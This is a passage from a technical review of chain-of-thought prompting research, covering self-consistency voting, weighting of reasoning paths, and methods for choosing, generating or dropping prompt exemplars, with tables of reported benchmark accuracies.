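Wang and colleagues sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.5 for the smaller Google models and 0.7 for PaLM. For GPT-3 they used a temperature of 0.7 without limiting the number of tokens. When they varied the settings on GSM8K, voting generally kept its advantage over greedy decoding.

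### Counting the paths or weighting them

A vote treats all paths as equal. It might seem better to give more weight to paths that the model considers more probable, and Wang and colleagues tried this in several ways. They used either the full probability of a path, which is the product of its token probabilities, or a version normalized for length. For a path of K tokens t₁, …, t_K, the normalized weight is

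exp[(1/K) Σₖ log P(tₖ | E, x, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)]

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a path does not lose weight just by being long. For each kind of weight, the researchers chose the answer whose paths had either the largest total weight or the largest average weight. The table shows PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K, SVAMP (simpler word problems), and the harder part of ARC (multiple-choice science questions).

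| Rule for choosing the answer | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC, harder part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 74.4% | 86.6% | 88.7% |
| Sum of length-normalized weights | 74.1% | 86.8% | 88.7% |
| Sum of full probabilities | 59.9% | 76.2% | 83.5% |
| Greedy decoding, one path | 56.5% | 79.0% | 85.2% |
| Average of full probabilities | 56.3% | 73.0% | 82.3% |
| Average of length-normalized weights | 22.1% | 40.5% | 51.7% |

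The length-normalized sum does about as well as the vote because Wang and colleagues found that different paths had very similar normalized weights, so adding the weights is almost the same as counting the paths. They conclude that the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated and do little to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, which is why earlier researchers had trained verifiers.

Summing full probabilities works poorly because small differences per token multiply into large ones. If two 60-token paths have geometric mean probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85 per token, their normalized weights are nearly equal, but their full probabilities are about 0.0018 and 0.00006, so the first path counts 31 times as much. Length has a similar effect. At 0.90 per token, a 90-token path counts about 1/24 as much as a 60-token one, even if the extra sentences are correct. One or two short, fluent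 paths can therefore outweigh all the others. On SVAMP and ARC, summing full probabilities did worse than using a single greedy path.

Full probabilities would be the wrong weights even if all paths had the same length. The model already draws probable paths more often, so weighting paths by probability counts it twice. In the bicycle example, each path's expected contribution becomes the square of its probability. The answer 25 then scores 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.1025 and the answer 40 scores 0.30² = 0.09, so 25 loses most of its lead.

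Averages do worse because dividing by the number of paths removes the advantage of an answer that many paths agree on. If 22 paths reach the right answer with an average normalized weight of 0.88, and one path reaches a wrong answer with a weight of 0.91, the wrong answer wins. When there are many wrong answers, each from a single path, at least one is likely to have an unusually high weight, which explains the 22.1% score on GSM8K. Averaging full probabilities lowers the score less, probably because the most probable path is so much more probable than the rest that its answer wins even after the division. That rule is close to picking the most probable sample, and it scores almost the same as greedy decoding on GSM8K.

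The early version of the paper reported that voting worked "significantly better" than weighting by probability. The later results show that this is true of only some weights. Length-normalized sums do as well as a simple vote, but no better, and the vote doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* (2023) repeated the comparison and found that the unweighted vote generally did best. Later researchers looked for weights that better predict correctness.

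### Gains by model and task

Wang and colleagues tested four model families: LaMDA, PaLM, OpenAI's GPT-3 series, and UL2, an openly released Google model with 20 billion parameters. From the GPT-3 series they used two models that OpenAI had trained on code, code-davinci-001 and the newer code-davinci-002. They sampled 40 paths per question and averaged the accuracy over ten runs, with a standard deviation of at most half a point. Each cell of the table gives accuracy with one greedy chain, followed by accuracy with the vote. The algebra column covers the five-option problems that Ling and colleagues collected in 2017.

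| Model | GSM8K | Algebra, five options | StrategyQA | ARC, harder part | Joining four last letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 53.3 → 54.9 | 42.9 → 49.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| LaMDA 137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 55.1 → 59.8 | 8.2 → 8.2 |
| code-davinci-001 | 14.6 → 23.4 | 18.9 → 25.6 | 56.7 → 61.7 | 43.1 → 53.7 | 7.8 → 10.0 |
| code-davinci-002 | 60.1 → 78.0 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 | 83.6 → 87.5 | 70.4 → 73.4 |
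| PaLM 540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 75.3 → 81.6 | 85.2 → 88.7 | 65.8 → 70.8 |

The figures in this table are exactly comparable only with each other. For example, Wei and colleagues earlier measured 14.3% for LaMDA on GSM8K with the same eight exemplars, compared with 17.1% here.

On GSM8K, stronger models gained more from voting, especially when the gain is measured as a share of errors removed. Voting removed 41% of PaLM's errors and 45% of code-davinci-002's, but 13% of LaMDA's and 3% of UL2's. A vote can fix a wrong greedy answer only if the right answer has more total probability than any other, which presumably happens more often in a strong model. UL2's zero on the letter puzzle is the extreme case, since voting can't help a model that hardly ever writes the right answer.

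Voting could add little where strong models were already nearly perfect. On MultiArith, a set of fairly easy multi-step word problems, it raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 96.2% to 100.0% and LaMDA's from 51.8% to 75.7%.

Voting helped less on StrategyQA than on GSM8K for every model, as one would expect with yes/no questions. But the answer format isn't the only influence, since voting also helped little on the letter puzzle, which has open-ended answers.

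Voting raised accuracy on GSM8K well above the previous record of 55%, set by GPT-3 with a trained verifier. This was a large gain for a method that needs no training, although much of it came from better models. With a vote over 40 sampled answers, code-davinci-001 reached only 23.4%, even though Wang and colleagues list it at the same 175 billion parameters as the record holder. A trained verifier was therefore still far better than voting for a model of that quality.

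The vote also helped on some tasks where writing out steps had lowered scores. One is RTE, in which the model judges whether one statement follows from another. PaLM scored 84.8% with ordinary exemplars and 79.1% with a greedy chain of thought, but 86.3% with a vote over 40 chains. The ordinary prompt lost little by getting only one attempt, because for a one-word answer greedy decoding already returns the most probable word and a vote would only find it again. Zhou (2025) raises this issue in a later lecture, *LLM Reasoning*, by asking the audience whether they would still sample if the model answered directly, without steps.

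But voting did not always recover the accuracy lost by using a chain of thought instead of answering directly. *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, July 2022), a follow-up paper, tested PaLM on the sentiment of film reviews. PaLM scored 94.6% when it answered directly, 87.8% with a greedy chain and 91.1% with a vote. On judging whether two questions mean the same thing, it scored 84.1%, 75.6% and 78.9%, in the same order. The researchers suspect that such questions and answers were so common in the training data that PaLM could answer from memory, and that generating an explanation interfered with this.

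### More samples and other uses for them

Sampling forty paths produces about 40 times as much output as sampling one. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten because accuracy usually levels off quickly. The paper gives exact figures for UL2 and compares the method with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called beams, extends each by a token, and again keeps the most probable results. Beam search considers more candidates than greedy decoding does when looking for a probable text, but with one beam the two are identical. The table shows UL2's accuracy on the five-option algebra problems.

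| Number of paths or beams | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over sampled paths | 19.7% | 24.9% | 25.3% | 26.7% | 26.9% |
| Vote over all beams | 23.6% | 19.8% | 21.2% | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| Most probable beam only | 23.6% | 19.3% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 10.2% |

A single sampled path scored 19.7%, below the 23.6% from greedy decoding, because sampling sometimes picks an improbable token that spoils the chain. Voting over five paths was enough to make up this loss. Increasing the number of paths from five to 40 added only two points, which could easily be noise with about 250 test questions.

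On MultiArith, UL2 kept improving for longer. Its accuracy was 9.5% with one path, 11.3% with five and 14.7% with 40, so most of the gain came after the fifth path. Five or ten paths may therefore be too few for a weak model on hard questions, where the right answer is only slightly more common than the next most common answer.

Results from beam search are good evidence against looking for the most probable text. As the number of beams rose from one to 40, the accuracy of the most probable beam fell from 23.6% to 10.2%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Voting over all 40 beams raised accuracy to 24.2%, compared with 26.9% for voting over samples. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the beams being too alike. Beams are also not sampled in proportion to their probability, so counting their answers does not estimate each answer's total probability, as marginalizing requires.

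Sample-and-rank draws the same samples but returns only the path with the highest probability. With code-davinci-001, it improved on greedy decoding, but by much less than voting did. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It proves, under idealized assumptions, that part of the error of self-consistency is never larger than the corresponding error when each path is scored by its probability, and is smaller when the vote combines several correct paths to the same answer. The reason is the same as in the bicycle example, where ranking would return 40.

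Two other comparisons kept greedy decoding and varied the prompt instead. In the first, the researchers put the eight exemplars in 40 different orders, generated one greedy answer for each, and took a vote. This raised LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for a vote over 40 samples from a single prompt. In the second, a vote across three different sets of exemplars gave 18.6%, though it combined only three answers. Apparently, most greedy chains make the same mistakes when the exemplars are reordered, while sampling lets the reasoning vary.

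Sampling from varied prompts brought little improvement over sampling from one. With PaLM, 40 paths sampled from a single prompt scored 74.4%. One path from each of 40 different prompts scored 75.4% or 73.8%, depending on whether the prompts differed in their chains of thought or in the order of their exemplars. Which score goes with which kind of prompt is unclear, because the two are swapped between the March paper and the July follow-up.

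The comparison with votes across several models is much less informative. Wang and colleagues took one greedy answer each from LaMDA and PaLM and reported 36.9% on GSM8K, far below PaLM's own 56.5%. They attribute the drop to the weaker model. But when two models disagree, neither answer has a majority, so the result depends on how one breaks the tie. A random choice gives the average of the two models' scores, which is 36.8%. The other two pairs also came close to their averages, with 36.6% against 35.6% and 16.0% against 15.9%. These results are therefore almost no evidence about whether a larger group of different models could vote well. The only combination in which one answer could outvote another was PaLM, LaMDA and code-davinci-001. It scored 33.3%, but two of the three models were right less than a fifth of the time.

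### The exemplars behind the votes

Wang and colleagues describe self-consistency as unsupervised and write that it "requires no additional human annotation". Nobody has to label the sampled paths, train a verifier or write more solutions than chain-of-thought prompting already needs. But people still had to write the exemplars in the prompts that produced every path in the main experiments.

For arithmetic, the team reused the eight exemplars from January. New tasks needed new exemplars, which are in the appendix: four for ARC, four for each of two sets of factual questions, and, for two tests of whether one statement follows from another, four for RTE and six for ANLI. For e-SNLI, a similar test, the team used six explanations that crowd workers had written for the original dataset. Voting doesn't change how much has to be written by hand.

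The exemplars' answer format also matters more for a vote than for a single greedy answer. To count 40 answers, a program has to find each one and recognize when two are the same, whereas a person can read a single answer in any format. In the July follow-up, Wang and colleagues noticed that PaLM kept to the required answer options somewhat less reliably without exemplars, even when the prompt listed the options. Voting was still possible without exemplars and brought a large gain.

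If voting made the choice of exemplars unimportant, any quickly written set would do, which would also reduce the work of writing them. Wang and colleagues wrote three sets of reasoning chains and tested each on GSM8K with PaLM 540B.

| Exemplars | Greedy decoding | Vote over 40 paths | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, used in the main experiments | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 points |
| Set 2 | 54.6% | 72.1% | 17.5 points |
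| Set 3 | 54.0% | 70.4% | 16.4 points |

The paper calls self-consistency "quite robust" to the choice of prompt. This is true of the gain, which was large for all three sets of examples. Even the worst set with voting scored far better than the best set without it. But the gap between the best and worst sets was 4.0 points with voting, compared with 2.5 points with greedy decoding. Three sets are too few to conclude that voting widens such gaps, and each score has a sampling error of more than a point, but there is no sign that voting narrows them.

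The July follow-up reports a similar result on the first part of ANLI. Three phrasings of the question gave PaLM 68.8%, 67.9% and 68.3% with greedy chains, and 78.5%, 76.6% and 76.9% with voting. Again, every score rose by roughly nine points, and the differences between phrasings remained.

This is because the marginalization sum runs over chains c, while the exemplars E stay fixed. More samples average out random variation between chains, but all 40 come from the same prompt. If the exemplars make a misreading more likely, they do so in every sample, and the vote counts that misreading each time it occurs. Voting raises the score even of a prompt whose chains contain wrong numbers, but the prompt still matters.

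The follow-up also averages over prompts, which it varies by having the model write new chains for the exemplar questions to replace the human-written ones. The researchers acknowledge that a few human-written chains are "still required" to start the procedure. They also noticed that the model imitates the style of those chains. If all of them follow a pattern such as "The first … the second …", the generated chains tend to follow it too, so the vote is taken over less varied reasoning.

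## Choosing, generating or dropping the examples (2022 to 2023)

Most follow-up work reused the eight arithmetic exemplars that Wei and colleagues wrote in January 2022, as Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) note in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*. Nobody had shown that these were the best ones to use. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models* that a fixed set may not suit a new task, and that nobody knew which questions were most worth annotating. They do not object to the effort of writing exemplars, which they call trivial for a set of eight.

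Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, considered preparing examples more of a burden. Someone has to pick the questions, then get the order, number of steps and style right, and only testing shows whether a style works. The differences between annotators in 2022 support that point. Researchers who wanted to avoid writing exemplars dropped them or had the model produce them, while those concerned about which questions to use kept human solutions and looked for better questions.

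### Dropping the exemplars

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced all the exemplars with one sentence. Their method, zero-shot chain of thought, calls the model twice:

1. The program writes the question, followed by "A: Let's think step by step." The model continues with a chain of thought.
2. The program puts all of this text back into the prompt and adds the start of a final sentence, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and the program takes the first number.

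With exemplars, one call is enough, because they show the model how to end its answer.

Most of the experiments used text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 model that had scored 46.9% on GSM8K with the eight hand-written exemplars. Without exemplars, the added sentence raised its accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith. In the same experiments, two exemplars with chains of thought gave 41.3% and 84.8%, so on GSM8K the sentence helped about as much as two exemplars. Eight exemplars gave 48.7% and 93.0% with chains of thought, but only 15.6% and 33.8% without them. Like chain-of-thought exemplars, the added sentence did not work on small models.

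Some of the other gains came from the format of the answer. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose from 12.7% without steps to 54.8% with them, but guessing on yes/no questions should score about 50%, so the model was almost certainly not giving usable answers without steps. When Kojima and colleagues ended both prompts with a plain "The answer is", the scores were 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them. The same check left the GSM8K gain almost unchanged. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6% with steps. The chains were often reasonable, but the model tended to list several options when it could not narrow them down to one.

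The wording also mattered. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, where the model scored 17.7% without one. "Let's think step by step" did best, "First," came close at 77.3%, and "Let's think" reached only 57.5%. With "Don't think. Just feel." the model scored 18.8%, and with "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%. People therefore still had to find a good phrase by testing candidates on questions with known answers, but only once, because the study used the same phrase for all twelve tests.

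### Exemplars written by the model

If a model can solve questions without exemplars, its solutions can serve as exemplars in the prompt for other questions. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of choosing questions for the model to solve with the "step by step" sentence. On MultiArith, choosing the questions most similar to the new one gave 82.8% accuracy, while choosing eight at random gave 86.2%. Hand-written exemplars reached 91.7%.

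Similar questions did worse as exemplars because the model repeated the mistakes in their solutions. In one test question, a chef has cooked 8 of 15 potatoes, each potato takes 9 minutes, and the model must work out how long the rest will take. The correct answer is 7 × 9 = 63 minutes. The most similar questions were about the same chef with different numbers. For one with 13 potatoes, 5 already cooked, and 6 minutes each, the model had answered 78 minutes, the time for all 13, instead of 48. With such solutions in the prompt, it answered the test question with 135 minutes, again the time for all the potatoes, but with random exemplars it gave the correct answer.

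To measure this effect, Zhang and colleagues took the 128 of 600 MultiArith questions that the model had got wrong without exemplars. With similar questions in the prompt, it still failed on 46.9% of them, compared with 25.8% with random ones. Similarity did no harm when people had written the solutions. The model then scored 48.0% on GSM8K with similar questions and 47.6% with random ones, and 39.7% and 36.2% on the five-option algebra problems. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

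The team's own method, Auto-CoT, therefore looks for questions that differ from one another:

1. A small language model turns every test question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program sorts the vectors into as many clusters as it needs exemplars, usually eight.
2. In each cluster, the program starts with the question closest to the center and has the large model solve it with "Let's think step by step".
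3. It accepts the solution if the question has at most 60 tokens and the chain at most five steps. For arithmetic with free-form answers, the answer must also appear in the chain. Otherwise it tries the next question.
4. The accepted solutions, one per cluster, become the exemplars for every test question.

Clustering helps because the model's errors are concentrated in certain clusters. In one of the eight MultiArith clusters, the model got 52.3% of the questions wrong, but Auto-CoT takes only one exemplar from that cluster. The filters in the third step remove some of the remaining errors on GSM8K, cutting the average number of wrong chains among the eight exemplars from 3.0 to 1.7. On StrategyQA, an average of 2.3 of the six chains were wrong with or without the filters, which is unsurprising because a chain's length is a poor guide to whether its facts are right.

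The table compares accuracy with text-davinci-002 and one greedy chain per question. AddSub and SingleEq are sets of easy word problems.

| Test | "Step by step" sentence only | Hand-written exemplars | Auto-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.7% | 46.9% | 47.9% |
| MultiArith | 78.7% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| SVAMP | 63.7% | 68.9% | 69.5% |
| AddSub | 74.7% | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| SingleEq | 78.7% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
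| Algebra, five options | 33.5% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 64.6% | 73.5% | 74.4% |
| StrategyQA | 54.8% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Joining four last letters | 57.6% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| Coin flips | 91.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

Auto-CoT equals or beats the hand-written exemplars on every test, but mostly by a point or less, so it is safest to conclude that it matches them. The comparison also slightly favors Auto-CoT, because it built a new set of exemplars for each test, while five of the six arithmetic tests shared the same hand-written set.

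Results with code-davinci-002 were more mixed. Auto-CoT scored 93.2% on MultiArith, below the 96.8% for hand-written exemplars, but led on GSM8K by 62.8% to 59.4%. The GSM8K lead is doubtful because other papers report between 60.1% and 63.1% for the same model and hand-written exemplars. A new method can therefore appear to gain about three points just from the choice of baseline.

Auto-CoT needs no hand-written solutions, but it does need a batch of questions before it can start. For questions that arrive 30 at a time, Zhang and colleagues solved the first batch without exemplars and drew exemplars for later batches from it. From the second batch on, accuracy on MultiArith was comparable to that with hand-written exemplars.

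Auto-CoT judges a solution mainly by its length. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting*, use agreement instead. They sample m reasoning paths for every test question without exemplars and keep only those that reach the most frequent answer. They then score each question by its normalized entropy, where p(a) is the share of paths that end in the answer a:

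H = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a) / log m

H is 0 if all the paths agree and 1 if they all end differently. The best candidates have a low H and chains that don't repeat themselves. Repetition matters because the model copies it. In one test, PaLM 62B was given an exemplar that was correct but stated each step several times, and it answered a question about Henry's birthday money by writing "He had 11 dollars" over and over. After choosing the exemplars, the program samples m new paths for each question and takes a vote over the paths from both rounds.

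Using the model's own most consistent answers as exemplars raised average accuracy on six arithmetic and logic tests by 10 to 15% for PaLM 62B and GPT-3, and by more than 3% for PaLM 540B, compared with voting without exemplars. Wan and colleagues report that this often matched or beat hand-written exemplars. The risk is that the model's answers can also agree when it consistently misreads a question, and nobody checks them.

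When correct answers are available, a program can check the model's answers against them. In Automate-CoT, Shum and colleagues have the model write one chain for each training question and discard the chains that end in a wrong answer, until they have a pool of 100. The program then learns which combination of four to eight exemplars works best. For each position in the prompt, it assigns every exemplar in the pool a probability of being drawn. It draws several prompts at random, measures the probability the model gives to the correct answers with each, and makes the exemplars in the better prompts more likely to be drawn again. After five passes over 100 training questions, it keeps the combination with the highest accuracy on 100 other questions.

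With text-davinci-002, Automate-CoT raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points over hand-written exemplars on eleven tests. Part of this gain may come from the pool of candidate examples alone, because on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA even random draws from it beat the hand-written exemplars on average, though the results varied a lot. People still have to supply correct answers to at least 200 questions, but they don't have to write out the reasoning steps.

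In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) go furthest in fitting the exemplars to the question. They use a single prompt to have the model recall three relevant problems, solve them, and then solve the new one. In one example, an airline crew of six receives three steak and three fish meals at random, and the model has to find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 first made up three problems about drawing colored balls or marbles from a bag without replacement, then correctly calculated 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

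Yasunaga and colleagues call this analogical prompting and report an average gain of four points over the earlier methods with and without exemplars. The method needs no collection of questions or human solutions, but it depends heavily on the model. Larger models did better with problems they made up than with problems retrieved from existing data, and the reverse was true of smaller ones. The instructions also have to ask for distinct problems, because some models otherwise write the same one repeatedly.

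### Choosing the solutions with the most steps

Fu and colleagues kept human-written solutions but chose the eight with the most steps for the prompt. On GSM8K, these averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 for the standard hand-written exemplars and 2.8 for random training problems. With text-davinci-002 and greedy decoding, accuracy was 55.4% with the longest solutions, 48.1% with the standard exemplars and 49.7% with random ones.

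Harder exemplars also make the prompt longer, so Fu and colleagues tested whether length explained the gain. They compared eight exemplars of nine steps each with 24 exemplars of three steps each, so that both prompts contained 72 steps. On 200 GSM8K problems set aside for such tests, the prompt with eight long exemplars scored 58.5% and the one with 24 short exemplars scored 51%. The number of steps in each exemplar apparently matters more than the total number of steps in the prompt.

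The rule requires no extra writing where solutions already exist. Where they didn't, the team wrote solutions for the eight longest questions. On MathQA, a noisier set of math problems, retrieving similar solved questions scored 69.5%, against 42.5% for the rule. But many of the test questions were near copies of training questions with different numbers, and retrieval required written solutions to more than 10,000 training questions.

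### Annotating the questions the model is least sure of

Diao and colleagues also kept a human writer, but let the model's own disagreement decide what the person should write about. Their method, Active-Prompt, borrows from active learning, in which a program picks the data that would be most useful to label. It has four steps:

1. Take a pool of up to 1,000 training questions and have the model answer each one k times. The main experiments used k = 10.
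2. Compute the disagreement u = h/k for each question, where h is the number of different answers.
3. Have a person write the steps and the answer for the questions with the highest u, eight of them for GSM8K.
4. Use these as the exemplars for every test question, sample 40 paths and take a vote.

If five attempts at a question give 18, 18, 26, 14 and 18, there are three different answers, so u = 3/5. This measure ignores how often each answer occurs. The answers 18, 18, 26, 26 and 14 also give 3/5, although 18 is now tied with 26. Diao and colleagues also tested entropy, which is 0.95 in the first case and 1.05 in the second. On yes/no questions, u is almost useless because a nine-to-one split gives the same value as a five-to-five split, so they took the frequencies into account for StrategyQA.

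Two other measures worked less well. Exemplars chosen by the variance of the numerical answers scored 75.2% on GSM8K with code-davinci-002, below the 78.0% for the standard exemplars. The model's own confidence ratings failed as a measure because the model was overconfident. In one problem, a car's tires last 10,440,000 rotations and turn 145,000 times a month, so they need replacing after six years. The model divided 145,000 by 10,440,000, answered 0.0139 years and rated its answer "very confident".

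Active-Prompt uses newly written exemplars and selects questions the model is uncertain about, so either change could affect accuracy. To separate the two effects, the same annotator also wrote solutions to randomly chosen training questions. The table gives GSM8K accuracy with a vote over 40 paths.

| Exemplars | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| The standard eight | 58.2% | 78.0% |
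| Random questions, newly annotated | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| Most uncertain questions, newly annotated | 73.2% | 82.2% |
| Most uncertain questions, with GSM8K's own solutions | not reported | 84.0% |

Replacing the standard exemplars with new solutions to random questions raised the score by 5.7 points with text-davinci-002 but only 0.6 with code-davinci-002. The larger gain is hard to interpret because Diao and colleagues took most of their scores for the standard exemplars from earlier papers. Much of it may come from the sentence "Let's think step by step", which the new exemplars contain. When Fu and colleagues added that sentence to the standard exemplars, they measured 64.0%, where this table has 58.2%.

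The comparison between random and uncertain questions is better evidence, because the annotator and the procedure stayed the same. Switching to uncertain questions added 9.3 points with text-davinci-002 and 3.6 with code-davinci-002. But the random questions have only one score per model, so it is unclear how much another random draw would change it.

The second annotator's solutions were ones that contractors had already written for the GSM8K training data. They did slightly better than the new ones, so who wrote the solutions apparently mattered less than which questions were chosen. GSM8K itself would not have needed any new solutions.

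Without voting, the gains were smaller. With exemplars that text-davinci-002 had selected for itself, its greedy accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 46.9% to 48.4%. Comparing this with the 73.2% in the table doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because code-davinci-002 selected the exemplars for that result. The later text-davinci-003 rose from 61.7% to 67.2% with its own selection, and the 2023 chat model gpt-3.5-turbo rose from 74.2% to 77.1%.

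Active-Prompt may work partly because the questions it selects, which the model is uncertain about, have long solutions. One is about a freelancer with $4,000 and three clients, who each pay an amount that depends on earlier ones. The selected exemplars averaged 160 words. Diao and colleagues lengthened the standard chains to 155 words to test whether length alone helped, but accuracy with gpt-3.5-turbo fell from 74.2% to 69.4%.

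Choosing harder problems, however, is different from writing wordier solutions to easy ones. On GSM8K, choosing the problems with the most steps did about as well as Active-Prompt, which chooses by disagreement. It scored 76.3% with gpt-3.5-turbo, against 77.1% for Active-Prompt. With code-davinci-002 and voting, Fu and colleagues reached 82.6% this way, against 82.2% for Active-Prompt. Choosing by disagreement may therefore be largely a way to find multi-step problems. Active-Prompt was clearly better on SVAMP, where it scored 85.5%, against 79.9% for choosing by steps.

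Questions selected using one model's uncertainty also work for other models. With questions selected using the uncertainty of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 78.7% on GSM8K, slightly more than with questions selected using its own uncertainty. A question's usefulness thus seems to depend on the question itself rather than on gaps in a particular model's ability. This also means a cheap model can be used to select the questions.

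Three of the tests, SVAMP, SingleEq and another set of word problems called ASDiv, have no training questions, so Diao and colleagues took the exemplars from GSM8K. With code-davinci-002, the gains over the standard exemplars on these three tests were only 0.6 to 1.9 points, compared with 4.2 on GSM8K and 3.1 on the algebra problems. Diao and colleagues suggest that the gains may be smaller because the exemplars came from a different dataset.

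That is plausible but uncertain, because the model already got about 87% or more of the questions right on the three borrowed tests, which left little to gain. Borrowed exemplars removed 14% of the errors on SVAMP, while the algebra problems' own exemplars removed only 6% of the errors on those problems. StrategyQA and the letter puzzle gained less than a point each, even though they had their own training questions.

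Active-Prompt still requires a person to write four to eight solutions per task, about as many as before, so it makes better use of that work but doesn't reduce it. It also needs a pool of questions and up to 10,000 sampled answers, less than a fifth of the number required for a 40-path vote on the GSM8K test. The main experiments used the standard hand-written exemplars to answer the pool questions, but these were not needed, since replacing them with "Let's think step by step" led to the same 82.2% on GSM8K.

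Diao and colleagues and Wan and colleagues both choose questions by whether the model's sampled answers agree. Diao and colleagues select questions on which the answers disagree, which makes sense because a person then supplies the right answer. Wan and colleagues have to use the model's own answers in their examples, so it makes sense that they select questions on which those answers agree.

### The value of exemplars before and after voting

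Voting greatly reduces the accuracy lost by omitting exemplars. Wang and colleagues tested PaLM 540B on GSM8K with the "step by step" sentence alone, and a vote over 40 paths raised its accuracy from 43.0% to 69.2%. With the eight hand-written exemplars, voting raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%, so the advantage of the exemplars fell from 13.5 points to 5.2. Kojima and colleagues give 70.1% for the vote without exemplars, which would make the remaining advantage 4.3 points. On MultiArith, the advantage of the exemplars fell from 28.6 points to 10.3.

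One likely reason is the kind of mistake the model makes without examples. Kojima and colleagues saw it reach the right answer and then change it by adding unnecessary steps, or only rephrase the question. These mistakes can easily differ between samples, so a vote tends to remove them.

But some of the narrowing is inevitable as scores approach 100%. On GSM8K, exemplars removed 24% of the errors before voting and 17% after it, a much smaller decline than the one in percentage points. On MultiArith, the share of errors removed rose from 84% to 94%. Exemplars therefore still helped after voting, but 40 samples without exemplars could do better than eight exemplars with a single greedy answer.

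For someone who already has exemplars and wants better ones, the table shows how much three selection methods gained over the standard eight on GSM8K.

| Method | Model | Gain with one greedy chain | Gain with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with the most steps | text-davinci-002 | 7.3 points | 7.5 points |
| Solutions with the most steps | code-davinci-002 | 5.6 points | 8.0 points |
| Automate-CoT | text-davinci-002 | 2.8 points | 9.6 points |
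| Automate-CoT | code-davinci-002 | 4.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Active-Prompt | code-davinci-002 | 3.9 points | 4.2 points |

Voting did not noticeably reduce the gain in any of these comparisons. The two largest figures in the last column probably exaggerate the gain, because both depend on low scores for the standard exemplars. Fu and colleagues measured 74.6% for code-davinci-002 with voting, but Wang and colleagues had found 78.0%, which would cut the gain from 8.0 points to 4.6. The 9.6-point gain for Automate-CoT uses the same 58.2% baseline as the Active-Prompt comparison, and would shrink to 3.8 points with the 64.0% that Fu and colleagues measured.

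Even with these corrections, gains of about four to eight points remain, presumably because all the votes still come from the same prompt.

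## What happens when the examples are wrong or do not fit the question (2022 to 2025)

Better exemplars raised accuracy, but those gains don't show what a model uses from an exemplar. Some researchers kept the exemplar questions and corrupted the reasoning, to test whether the content of the steps matters. Others kept the reasoning correct and tried the prompt on longer questions or questions of another kind, to test how closely the exemplars have to resemble the new question. The two issues are easy to confuse because an exemplar with nonsensical reasoning can still closely resemble the new question.

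### Exemplars with wrong steps

In the self-consistency paper, Wang and colleagues replaced every number except the final answer in the eight arithmetic chains with a random one. In one exemplar, a parking lot holds 3 cars and 2 more arrive. The corrupted chain starts with 7 cars, adds 6, and ends with 7 + 6 = 5. With these exemplars, LaMDA 137B's greedy accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 17.1% to 14.9%. Voting over 40 paths raised accuracy to 23.4%, compared with 27.7% for voting with the correct exemplars.

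The test was meant to imitate small mistakes by annotators, and Wang and colleagues conclude that voting can "fill in the gaps". The corrupted prompt with voting beat the correct prompt without it. But the wrong numbers lowered accuracy by 2.2 points without voting and 4.3 points with it, so voting did not undo the damage. The corruption was also mild, because the sentences around the numbers still describe the right method, which is to add the new cars to those already there.

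A different team, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), also tested flawed exemplars in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewriting the same eight by hand. Their "invalid" chains repeat the facts in the question and end in the correct answer, but the steps in between are useless. They also made chains with the steps out of order and chains about something else entirely. In the exemplar below, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left.

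| Version | Chain of thought, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Valid | Together they had 32 + 42 = 74. They ate 35, which leaves 74 − 35 = 39. |
| Invalid | The sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. They ate 35, and 10 + 35 = 45, so 45 − 6 = 39 are left. |
| Out of order | They ate 32 + 42 = 74 and had 32 left. Leah began with 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister with 35, which makes 42. The answer is 39. |
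| Irrelevant | Patricia is donating 19 inches of hair and wants to keep 31, so she needs 19 + 31 = 50. She has 29, so 50 − 29 = 21 inches still have to grow. |

The next table shows accuracy on 800 GSM8K questions with greedy decoding. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google trained further on many tasks, including arithmetic with written-out steps.

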